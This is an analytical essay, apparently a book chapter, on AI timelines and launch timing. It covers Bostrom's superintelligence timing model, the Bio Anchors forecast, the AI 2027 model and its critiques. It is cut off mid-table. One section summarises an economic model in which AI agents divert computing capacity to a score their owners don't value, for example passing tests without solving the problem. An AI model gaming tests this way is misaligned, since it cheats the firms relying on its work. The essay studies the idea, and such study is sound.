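(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and k is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, it is best to launch when the risk reaches 19 percent, which takes about nine years from a starting risk of 50 percent. The best risk level for launching is 69 percent if the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, and about 3 percent if it halves each year.

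Some of these waiting times change far less than others when the assumptions change. With a starting risk of 80 percent that halves each year, the best wait is 4.6 years. It stays at 4.6 if people discount the future by 3 percent a year, and drops to 3.9 if life after superintelligence is also twice as good. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, the best wait starts at 14 years, rises to 76 with the same discounting, and drops to 27 with both changes.

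Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly, then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. This advice comes from a version of his model in which safety progress is fastest just after a deployable system exists. In one set of scenarios, progress is very fast for 0.3 years and then fairly fast for another year. About two-thirds of the recommended pauses end exactly when one of these periods ends, at 0.3 or 1.3 years. Researchers would plausibly learn most once they had the real system to study, but the lengths of the pauses come almost directly from the lengths he assumed for these periods.

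*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a related rule for an AI lab in the middle of development. A month's delay is worthwhile if the safety research done in that month reduces the danger still ahead by more than the danger the lab faces while it waits. The rule assumes that the lab then continues on exactly the same path as it would have without the delay. But if computing power grows during the delay, the lab will have more of it when work resumes, and Bostrom lists a sudden jump of this kind among the ways a pause could backfire.

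The ethical premise matters more than any of these refinements. Bostrom counts only people alive now, and says he is setting future generations aside and not recommending a policy. Suppose someone cares instead about how long humanity survives, and other causes have a 0.1 percent chance of ending it each year. Replacing the individual death rate with that figure lowers the risk at which launching is best from 19 percent to about 1 percent. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, considered humanity's survival and found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble. He also warned that selfish actors would have reason to accept higher risks.

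In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that the analysis leaves out what people want, including their concern for future generations. He thinks most people would turn down a chance to live to 1,000 if it came with a high chance of dying in 2030. He also objects that nobody would have asked them for their consent, and argues that developers should have it from a solid majority of the world's population. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, another critic argues that earlier generations who followed the same reasoning would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality.

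Defenders reply that voters and governments spend far more on the living than on distant generations, and that surveys don't find that most people consider extinction uniquely bad. Bostrom argues that concern for grandchildren favours waiting while concern for elderly parents favours speed, and that his calculation could be part of a broader moral view. These are good reasons to do the calculation, but they don't justify leaving future people out altogether, because a person can care more about the living without being indifferent to human extinction.

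Jan Kulveit predicted in the same discussion that people would quote the surgery comparison to argue for speed, then retreat to the stated assumptions when challenged, which would make the paper a chameleon model. Bostrom agreed this was plausible. The paper still usefully shows that delay loses lives, and that waiting is most valuable when risk is high and falling quickly. How much risk to accept at launch depends mainly on whose lives count.

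### Would market prices keep AI agents at work?

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models a less dramatic danger. Firms hand computing capacity to AI agents that partly pursue the firm's profit and partly pursue a score that their owner doesn't value. An agent therefore diverts some capacity from useful work to raising the score, for example by passing a test without solving the underlying problem.

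Diversion makes useful AI work scarcer. Because labour and AI are more productive together, firms then want fewer workers, and wages fall. Cheaper labour and scarcer AI make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, so an agent that cares about profit has more reason to do that work. Pinter calls this price discipline.

A second effect works in the opposite direction. When agents across the economy divert more capacity, a disaster that destroys part of everyone's income becomes more likely. The disaster would cut profits but not the agents' scores, so a higher chance of it makes useful work less rewarding relative to diverting capacity. Expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling. In an example where a disaster destroys 99 percent of output, the economy can settle with agents diverting either 3 percent or 87 percent of capacity.

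To get a sense of realistic numbers, Pinter described 10,000 software firms to four language models and questioned each model three times. He asked how much capacity agents would divert if there were no common danger, how likely a disaster would be if they diverted 10 percent, and how much income would remain after a disaster.

| | Central answers from the language models | Results after running the economic model |
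|---|---|---|
| Share of capacity diverted | 1 to 6.5%, with no common danger | 1.01 to 6.63% |
| Chance of a disaster in a year | 0.5 to 2.5%, if agents divert 10% | 0.10 to 1.33% |
| Income that survives a disaster | 80 to 90% | not a result |

The low diversion in the right-hand column is mostly the language models' own answer passed through the equations, and Pinter acknowledges that it is "largely an input". The economic model adds an estimate that the common danger increases diversion by at most 0.13 percentage points. It also shows that a high-diversion outcome could not exist alongside the low one for any of the twelve sets of central answers.

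Both additions are real results, but they depend on the same answers. In two of the 36 further scenarios that the language models supplied, the chances of a disaster were about 68 and 83 percent. Pinter also found a combination of values, all within one response's ranges, that allows high and low diversion to coexist. Twelve similar answers are weak evidence in any case, because the language models were trained on much of the same text and none of the answers came from measuring what agents do in firms.

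Price discipline still holds under several changes to the model, including letting firms hire before the agents choose and changing how output responds to more labour and AI. The feedback from common danger is less robust, because it disappears if a disaster reduces the agents' scores as much as it reduces profits.

Whether markets build too much AI is even less certain. In an economy with one industry, private investors build too much because they ignore the danger that their agents create for others. With two industries, one of them can end up with too little AI. In Pinter's example, using more AI to make devices leaves software relatively scarce, and higher software prices draw the software agents back to useful work. A small charge on AI capacity raises welfare if it applies to one industry and lowers welfare if it applies to the other. If customers can easily substitute devices for software,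 neither industry ends up with too little AI. A government would need to know which case applies before taxing a particular industry. Pinter suggests starting with data on how much capacity AI agents actually divert.

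## What did timeline models based on computing power get right and wrong?

Anyone deciding whether to race, pause or launch needs some idea of when very capable AI will be possible. In the early 2020s, most arguments about the date started from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when a developer could first afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her median was around 2050, which now looks much too late.

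### From a brain to a date

The model counts computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. It has four steps:

1. Estimate how many FLOP it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020.
2. Lower that number each year, because better algorithms get the same result from less computation.
3. Project the price of computation and the most that anyone will spend on training one system, which together give the computation a developer can buy.
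4. Find the first year in which a developer can buy as much as the training needs.

People often combine the second and third steps into *effective compute*, the computation used to train a system multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a developer uses ten times as much computation and its algorithms become twice as efficient, effective compute grows twentyfold.

The first step is the hardest, since nobody has trained such a system. Cotra took the human brain as a guide. She put its activity at about 10^15 FLOP a second, relying on an earlier report by Joe Carlsmith, and assumed that an AI model would need ten times as much because engineers' designs are often less efficient than evolved ones. For a brain-sized neural network, the cost of training is then:

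training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

The number of examples grows with the size of the network. The seconds per example, which Cotra calls the horizon, are how long the system must act before it can learn how well it did. (This differs from the time horizon in later forecasts, which measures how long a task a finished system can do.) With a horizon of 32 seconds, her median estimate implies roughly 30 trillion examples:

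10^16 × 32 × 3 × 10^13 = about 10^31 FLOP

Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She used three ranges for it and added three other comparisons with biology. The weights below come from *Biological Anchors*, a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten.

| Anchor | What training resembles | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's activity from birth to about age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
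| Short horizon | A brain-sized network learning from examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, examples of 9 hours to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | The activity of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

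The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. That anchor treats the average ancestor as a tiny worm. Multiplying about 10^21 animals by 10^4 FLOP a second and 10^16 seconds gives 10^41 FLOP.

The anchors' medians span thirteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but the extremes hardly affect the middle of the forecast. The three lowest anchors together have 35 percent of the weight and the medium-horizon anchor has the next 30 percent, so the halfway point falls near the centre of the medium-horizon anchor.

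In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so the medium-horizon training run would have cost $3 × 10^17, or 300,000 trillion dollars. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. If both halve every 2.5 years, the cost falls sixteenfold by 2025. She expected the largest training budget to reach $1 billion that year and then double every two years. The cost in 2025 would still be about 20 million times the budget, but the gap would shrink each year by a factor of:

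2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2) = about 2.5

At that rate, the gap closes in about 19 years, in 2044. The full model limits spending to about 1 percent of GDP, assumes some trends level off and uses a probability distribution for the computation needed. It gives a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

### What if AI speeds up its own development?

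In Cotra's model, spending grows and algorithms improve on a fixed schedule, however useful AI becomes. In Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, both speed up as AI becomes more capable. In his central case, training AI to do all human cognitive work would take 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and training it to do 20 percent of that work would take 10^32. As AI does more of the research on chips and algorithms, both improve faster, following an equation for ideas like the one in the growth models. Investors "wake up" when AI can do about 6 percent of cognitive work, and spending then grows faster. The central case reaches 20 percent automation around 2036 and full automation around 2040.

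The model also assumes that a single curve sets the computation needed for every level of automation. Users choose the requirement for full automation and the gap between 20 percent and full automation, and the code calculates every other level from those two numbers. One critic who read the code raised the requirement for full automation a thousandfold and left the 20 percent level unchanged. This should not affect earlier automation, but the curve stretched at both ends. The requirement for 5 percent automation fell to about a twelfth of its former value, and investors in the model recognized AI's potential about 2.5 years sooner. When the critic rewrote that part of the code, the early milestones no longer moved.

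In 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, released GATE, which connects the computation used for AI to a model of the whole economy. People in the model choose how much to consume now and how much to put into chips, research and other capital, given what automation will earn later, so investment doesn't simply follow an assumed trend. Users can therefore estimate how much spending would be worthwhile if AI were about to automate most work. But the results depend on how well investors foresee automation, which is at least as hard to measure as a spending trend.

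### Scoring the growth rates

Alexander revisited Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), using Epoch AI estimates based on data from 2020 to 2025. Cotra and Davidson had been fairly close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper. But they didn't account for training runs getting longer, and they greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. They assumed training would become 1.3 times as efficient each year, when it actually became about 3 times as efficient. By Alexander's figures, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold growth they assumed.

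He puts the distance from the systems of 2020 to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) at about twelve orders of magnitude. The time needed to cover that distance is 12 divided by the logarithm of the growth rate:

12 / log₁₀(3.6) = about 22 years

12 / log₁₀(10.7) = about 12 years

Counting from 2020, the date moves from 2042 to 2032.

Alexander took his comparison from John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model, but his figures differ from the update's, which are 2.5-fold growth assumed and about 12-fold observed. The observed figures differ because Alexander has physical computation growing 3.6-fold a year, while the update has it growing four- to fivefold. Both include a threefold gain from algorithms. The assumed figures are further apart. The update uses the default settings of Davidson's interactive model, and Cotra's own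 assumptions for the years after 2025 also multiply to about 2.5. Alexander's assumed figure of 3.6 may cover the years before 2025, when Cotra expected spending to rise faster, or it may be a slip, since it is the same as his figure for physical computation.

The choice affects how much of the error we blame on algorithms.

| | Alexander's figures | The update's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed growth in effective compute | 3.6-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year |
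| Observed growth | 10.7-fold | about 12-fold |
| Years to cover twelve orders of magnitude, as assumed | 22 | 30 |
| With only algorithmic progress corrected | 13 | 15 |
| With only physical computation corrected | 18 | 17 |
| With both corrected | 12 | 11 |

Correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress removes nearly all of the error if we use Alexander's figures, but physical computation matters almost as much if we use the update's. The update's assumed rate seems to summarize Cotra's forecast better, because it corresponds to thirty years from 2020, and 2050 is close to her median.

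Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one study of image recognition, which found that matching AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. She lowered that rate because she reasoned that researchers would find it harder to improve on a broad task than on a narrow benchmark. Her adjustment accounts for about a third of the gap between 1.3 and 3 on a logarithmic scale, and the study's own rate accounts for the rest. Later research found that algorithmic progress can look ten times faster or slower depending on the task. Matching AlexNet was an easy task with little left to gain, while developers of the most advanced AI still had plenty of room to improve.

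Cotra had warned readers that, of the model's four main components, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress." The other inputs were also hard to forecast. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts predicted several of the same quantities. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model and got a 35 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070, whereas Cotra's inputs gave 46 percent by 2050. By 2023 some of the tournament's forecasts for prices and spending already looked wrong, even though the forecasters had two more years of data than Cotra. By then she had moved her median estimate for transformative AI to 2040.

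### One bad number, or a bad method?

Alexander concludes that Cotra designed a good model but that one wrong parameter spoiled it. Progress since 2020 came largely from more computation and steadily better algorithms, as she had assumed. Alexander writes that when Crox put Epoch's growth rates into Davidson's model, it predicted AGI in 2030.

But the update changed both the growth rates and the estimate of how much computation full automation would need. The new growth rates alone moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034. For the second change, Crox estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5 percent of the work of AI research, and extrapolated from there. This cut the computation needed from 10^36 FLOP, a figure in line with Cotra's anchors, to 2 × 10^32, which alone moved the date from 2040 to 2032. Both changes together gave late 2028, and Crox's average across scenarios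 was 2030. So the corrected forecast that Alexander praises had also replaced the biological estimate with a judgement about current AI.

That supports the critics who reject the whole method. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that comparisons with biology couldn't reveal how much computation AI would need, and he expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. A critic who replied to Alexander's retrospective adds that averaging made the problem harder to see. Averaging improves an estimate when several methods measure the same quantity and their errors partly cancel, as when three people guess an ox's weight. Cotra's anchors are rival theories of what training requires. If none of them tells us anything about the true requirement, their average doesn't either, however respectable it looks. The critic finds the evolution anchor, whose estimated computation comes mostly from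 worms, especially unconvincing.

Alexander replies that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the answer. The weights in the table support him about the median but not about the tails. The long-horizon anchor, the evolution anchor and the possibility that every anchor is too low together have 35 percent of the weight, and they account for much of the model's one-in-five chance of no transformative AI this century. Anyone who used that figure was therefore relying on the anchors that are hardest to defend.

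Faster growth has also made the choice of anchor matter less. Assume effective compute starts at 10^23 FLOP in 2020, roughly what it took to train GPT-3, that year's leading language model. If it grows 3.6-fold a year, it reaches the lowest anchor's median in 2029 and the highest in 2052. At 10.7-fold a year, it reaches them in 2025 and 2037. A thousandfold error in an anchor shifts its date by about five years at the slower rate and three at the faster one. The lifetime anchor's date has passed without transformative AI, as Cotra expected when she gave that anchor a weight of 5 percent. The other five anchors are still untested. The supply side of her model has a good record once the growth rates are corrected, but its biological estimates of how much compute is needed have barely been tested, and agreement with what people in the field now expect doesn't test them.

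Yudkowsky's prediction of a new approach is harder to judge. Around 2024 developers began training "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and attributed it to these models. The critic of Alexander's retrospective counts reasoning models as the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, because they let systems improve without the usual hundredfold increase in training computation between generations. Alexander thinks the change was too small to count, given the twelve orders of magnitude to cover. But he concedes that Yudkowsky was right to argue more broadly that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, somebody would probably find a faster one first, so the date was likely to be earlier either way.

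Two other critics had come closer to identifying the model's actual fault. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two numbers, and that she had spent her time on the wrong ones. He mainly attacked the assumption that computation would keep getting cheaper, which has held up, but he also pointed out that her forecast of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, objected that the model understated the uncertainty because it used single values for the speed of algorithmic progress and the fall in computing prices.

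To illustrate Hobbhahn's point, suppose physical computation grows 2.8-fold a year, the rate that Alexander's figures imply Cotra and Davidson assumed. Suppose also that the yearly gain from algorithms is equally likely to be 1.3, 1.7 or 3 times. The highest figure is a guess at the rate for harder tasks. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude then takes 22, 18 or 13 years, which puts a third of the probability on a date around 2033 with the same anchors. Cotra's model put only about 10 percent on dates before 2031, mostly because it used a wide range for the computation needed but a very narrow one for how fast the supply would grow.

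Cotra let readers change her inputs, but trying a few changes doesn't always reveal which input affects the forecast most. In his first article, Alexander changed the weights, the limit on spending, economic growth, chip prices and algorithmic progress all at once. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes made little difference. But he had made algorithms improve faster and chip prices fall more slowly, so the two changes largely offset each other. Changing one input at a time, across the whole range that a sceptic might defend, would have shown how much the forecast depended on algorithmic progress.

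Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, defended the report on more modest grounds. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he called it the best available method but guessed that its dates were more likely to be too late than too early. In a follow-up on his blog, Cold Takes, he argued that it was better at bounding the date than at pinpointing it, because even by very demanding estimates, the computation needed would probably become affordable this century. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* adds that much of Yudkowsky's attack targeted assumptions the report never made.

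The bound has held up much better than the median. It holds if growth continues and one of the anchors is high enough, even if nobody knows which. Readers who dismissed the report because its inputs were guesses often acted as if transformative AI must be far away, though bad inputs could just as well have meant that it was near. Those who planned around 2050 also made a mistake, because the model was never that precise.

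### When the trend itself breaks

All these calculations assume that a growth rate will continue, so they go wrong if the rate changes. In November 2026 OpenAI published evidence that one important rate may have changed. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and use a number called the loss to measure how badly it predicts. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the figures to propose this measure as a basis for shared safety standards.

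Cotra, now at the AI testing organisation METR, and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's code (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If these figures are in natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next piece of code rose by about 2 percent a year before the change and by about 17 percent a year after it.

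If each tenfold increase in effective compute lowers the loss by the same amount, and OpenAI's base models had been gaining one order of magnitude of effective compute a year, then the new slope implies a gain of seven a year, or a ten-million-fold annual increase. A timeline model using that rate would cover Cotra's twelve orders of magnitude in under two years. It is more likely that the earlier rate was unusually low for OpenAI, or that loss and effective compute aren't linked so simply.

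gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, makes the case for a low earlier rate. On this account OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research in a few months. The break would then be a company catching up, which can happen only once. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true but thinks it should be the default explanation. The new slope also covers less than ten months of releases.

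Loss also leaves out a large part of what makes models capable. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) adds Anthropic's own loss curve and points out that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as writing code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of AI capabilities. In 2026, loss may have changed without a matching change in capabilities. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the break in OpenAI's loss doesn't appear in two capability indices. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs.

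Combining several companies into one trend can also mislead. nostalgebraist, who had earlier doubted Cotra's inputs, gave an example in a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). Progress at the frontier roughly doubled in speed in 2024, but almost all of that came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models had a similar speedup in late 2025. If each company sped up only once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning, the two accelerations in the combined trend give no reason to expect a third or to conclude that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

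Davidson reads the recent evidence differently in *Updates from METR report* (2026), which responds to a separate METR assessment of AI's effect on research at Anthropic. If that assessment is right, AI is already speeding up AI research more than he had expected, which he takes as strong evidence for shorter timelines. He raises his estimate of the chance of a runaway acceleration only moderately, because such an acceleration depends on whether the feedback would keep strengthening with a fixed supply of chips.

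The next year or so of data should help separate these explanations. If OpenAI was catching up, its loss should go back to falling slowly once it has used up the backlog of research. If AI is doing a growing share of the work, the fast decline should continue or steepen, and other companies should see it too. Until then, forecasters who extend the slope since February 2026 are assuming that AI is doing a growing share of the work, while those who extend the slope from 2022 to 2025 are assuming that OpenAI was catching up.

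## Why did curves fitted to the same data give such different dates?

The timeline model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 dropped Cotra's comparison with the brain and instead extended a trend in what AI systems can do. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent within about a year. To show that early 2027 was plausible, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when an AI company would first have a "superhuman coder". A company has one when it can use 5 percent of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer.

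Eli Lifland's median from the simpler of the two models was August 2027. His overall estimate was 2030, because he thought whatever the models left out would probably cause delays.

### What a time horizon measures

The data came from METR, which times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI systems. The systems nearly always succeed at tasks that take a person a few seconds and usually fail at tasks that take days. For each system, METR fits a logistic curve relating success rate to task length. The system's 80 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts an 80 percent success rate. Task length is the time a person would need, however long the AI takes.

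Using a logistic curve is itself a choice. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to mathematical puzzles, calls the curve convenient but says it doesn't explain how an AI system's reasoning breaks down on harder problems. Fitting a different curve put the systems in nearly the same order and gave horizons of similar size, so this choice seems to make little difference.

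In early 2025 the longest 80 percent horizon was 15 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Horizons had doubled about every 7 months since 2019, but about every 3.5 months since 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months.

They also had to decide what horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of working time and Lifland chose 10 years, counting 2,000 hours as a year. Lifland's figure is high because he thought METR's tasks were easier than real work of the same length.

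The horizon had doubled about nine times between GPT-3, for which METR estimated two seconds, and early 2025, when it was 15 minutes. It had to double ten more times to reach Jurkovic's threshold and sixteen more times to reach Lifland's, so both forecasts extended the trend over more doublings than the data covered.

### A rule that leads to infinity

Lifland gave a 45 percent chance to steady doubling, 45 percent to doubling that speeds up, and 10 percent to doubling that slows down. Jurkovic gave 50, 40 and 10 percent. For the case that speeds up, which they called superexponential, they assumed each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

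Let T₀ be the length of the first doubling and α the reduction, here 0.1. The time needed for n doublings is:

t = T₀ + T₀(1 − α) + T₀(1 − α)² + … = (T₀/α) × (1 − (1 − α)^n)

As n grows, (1 − α)^n shrinks towards zero, so the total time never exceeds T₀/α. With the published values, that limit is 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into those 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028.

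Rearranging gives the horizon H at time t, starting from H₀:

H = H₀ / (1 − αt/T₀)^k, with k = ln 2 / −ln(1 − α) = about 6.6

This curve has the same functional form as von Foerster's doomsday equation, but with an exponent of 6.6 instead of 0.99. Each doubling therefore uses up a tenth of the time left before the curve reaches infinity, compared with about half on von Foerster's curve.

| Date | Horizon if it doubles every 4.5 months | Horizon if each doubling is 10% quicker |
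|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| June 2026 | 2.5 hours | 3.6 hours |
| September 2027 | 25 hours | 2 months |
| July 2028 | 3 weeks | about 240 years |
| December 2028 | 1.5 months | infinite |

After fifteen months, the two curves are still so close that they would be hard to distinguish using a noisy benchmark. Two years after that, one has reached three weeks and the other more than two centuries.

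The accelerating curve also makes the threshold matter much less. Lifland's threshold is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. With steady doubling, that difference would add more than two years to the forecast, but on the accelerating curve it adds less than eight months.

The full model then subtracted time for AI speeding up research and for companies having better systems than they release, and added time for making the AI cheap and fast enough.

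### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. It describes a test by a Reddit user who changed the model's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026.

The formula T₀/α doesn't contain the starting horizon, so the date of infinity can't depend on it. Starting from 15 nanoseconds requires about 36 extra doublings, which would take over 13 years at a steady pace but delay a ten-year horizon by only eight months on the accelerating curve. The simulation's median did move, to 2035, presumably because more than half of the runs used the other curves.

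The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025, accepts the algebra but says the test should have changed the doubling time as well as the horizon. It attributes faster doublings to AI systems becoming more capable, so a system with a much shorter horizon should also have a much longer doubling time. If we run the 10 percent rule backwards from a doubling time of 4.5 months at a horizon of 15 minutes, the doubling time at 15 nanoseconds is about 16 years, and the horizon would take more than 160 years to become infinite.

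That is a good answer to the test, but the date still depends on T₀ and α. The model varied T₀ between runs but always held α at 10 percent, and Lifland and Jurkovic gave no reason for that figure. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled the reasoning as "We'll just set it to 0.9, seems roughly reasonable". The horizon would become infinite in September 2032 if α were 5 percent, and in September 2027 if it were 15 percent.

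### Should a horizon ever become infinite?

titotal found it unreasonable to expect an infinite horizon at all, since it seems to describe a task that a person could finish only with infinite time. The AI Futures Project replies that the horizon compares AI with people. An AI system that succeeds at least 80 percent of the time on every task people can do, however long, has an infinite 80 percent horizon by definition. METR's own researchers made this argument when they introduced the measure. If anyone ever builds such a system, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential.

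Skills such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes also help with long tasks of every kind. Someone who can manage a 100-year project may need to learn little more to manage a 500-year one, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires learning many separate things. titotal doubts that this holds for language models, which learn from examples. An amateur can complete a week-long job by following tutorials, but there are far fewer examples to copy for a job that takes a year.

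The argument from the definition is the stronger of the two, and it also explains why the curve goes from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks. Nobody could build the chips or collect the data for a tenfold better system in that time. But if an AI system's success rate barely falls as tasks get longer, raising that rate from just under 80 percent to just over can move the horizon from years to infinity.

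This makes the horizon a poor guide to ability in the range the forecast depends on. We can also know that the horizon will become infinite one day without knowing when. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland for AXRP, asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past data just as well and have the horizon become infinite in 2045. Lifland answered that the problem is unavoidable until forecasters find a trend they roughly agree on how to extend.

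He did try to estimate α. Without looking at what his answers implied, he estimated how much harder it is to go from one-hour tasks to four-hour tasks than from one week to four weeks, and made the same comparison between weeks and years. The first comparison implied an α of about 7 percent which, if held constant from March 2025, would make the curve reach infinity in July 2030. The second implied about 30 percent, which would move that date to June 2026. His intuitions don't fit a constant α, but he found no equally simple curve that fit them better.

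### What the code did

Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research. They represented this effect with a multiplier that started at about 1.1 in 2025 and, in Lifland's estimate, reached 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrived. In titotal's backcast, the overall speed of progress in 2022 was about 0.6, which implies that progress sped up by at least two-thirds in three years. But Jurkovic's own written guess was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30 percent faster.

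A multiplier below 1 also makes no sense, because it would mean that AI tools had been slowing researchers down. The cause turned out to be a programming error. Lifland had meant to interpolate the gain above 1, from 0.1 to 7.5, but the code interpolated the whole multiplier. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the two versions give:

intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

in the code: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

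Correcting this made the median date nine months later. It also brought the accelerating curve much closer to METR's past data. The AI Futures Project attributes the closer fit largely to luck, since nobody had run the model backwards before publication.

Lifland preferred the more complicated of the two models. It began with RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems on which a score of 1.5 roughly matches the best human experts. The model estimated when AI would reach that score, then added time for things the benchmark leaves out, such as working in very large codebases or without automatic feedback. Lifland and Jurkovic showed a logistic curve, fitted to past scores, that reached 1.5 in 2026.

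titotal looked for that calculation in the simulation code and found that it wasn't there. The simulation drew the date from ranges that the forecasters had typed in. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, while the range from the fitted curve ran only from early 2026 to early 2027.

The fit also depended on an assumed ceiling for the scores, set at 2.0. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the best fit implied that AI had already nearly reached its maximum, at less than half of the score required. He didn't believe that result either, but used it to show that early data on a logistic curve can't establish where the curve will level off.

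The AI Futures Project defends adjusting a fitted trend by judgement, and such adjustments are often sensible. The write-up included the forecasters' ranges, and the differences between them were a clue that no formula had produced them. But a reader who saw the fitted curve would naturally have thought that it supplied the date. The project agreed that the write-up was unclear and that the RE-Bench step had little purpose, and dropped the step from its next model.

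The best-known graph of the forecast, on the *AI 2027* website, had a similar problem. It showed METR's data with a curve rising steeply to a superhuman coder in March 2027, but no version of the model had produced that curve. The caption said that each doubling got 15 percent easier, while the model used 10 percent. The graph also left out the two earliest AI systems and plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes, twice its real horizon. Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo later added new AI systems to versions of this graph and presented the updated graphs as modest support for the forecast.

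The project apologised, and found that the curve didn't match its caption either, because of another programming error. It points out that the mistaken curve was higher in 2025 than the model's typical run, so plotting the real model would have made the new systems look like stronger support for the forecast. That may be so, but readers couldn't have known it, because they were judging the forecast by how well the data fitted a different curve.

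titotal made mistakes too, and marked them in the text. He had called the RE-Bench write-up a falsehood for leaving out the typed-in ranges, then found them in a table and withdrew the word. He had also written that an AI system able to do a thousand-year task would be superintelligent, until readers reminded him that some existing software took a thousand person-years to write.

### Six futures from one set of points

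The most important part of titotal's critique doesn't depend on any error in the code. He fitted the accelerating curve to METR's data, leaving out the speed-up from AI research, and got an α of 8.4 percent and a first doubling of 4.6 months. He then fitted a rival curve, "quadexp", in which the number of doublings per year rises by a fixed amount each year. Both curves have three adjustable numbers and fit the past almost equally well, but in 2030 the first gives an infinite horizon and quadexp gives a horizon of a few months.

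He went on to draw six curves, each with a story that someone might tell in its defence.

| Story | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is 20% quicker, and the early data don't count | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| The *AI 2027* accelerating curve, with AI speeding up research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The fast growth of 2024–2025 continues at a steady rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
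| Growth speeds up gradually ("quadexp") | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
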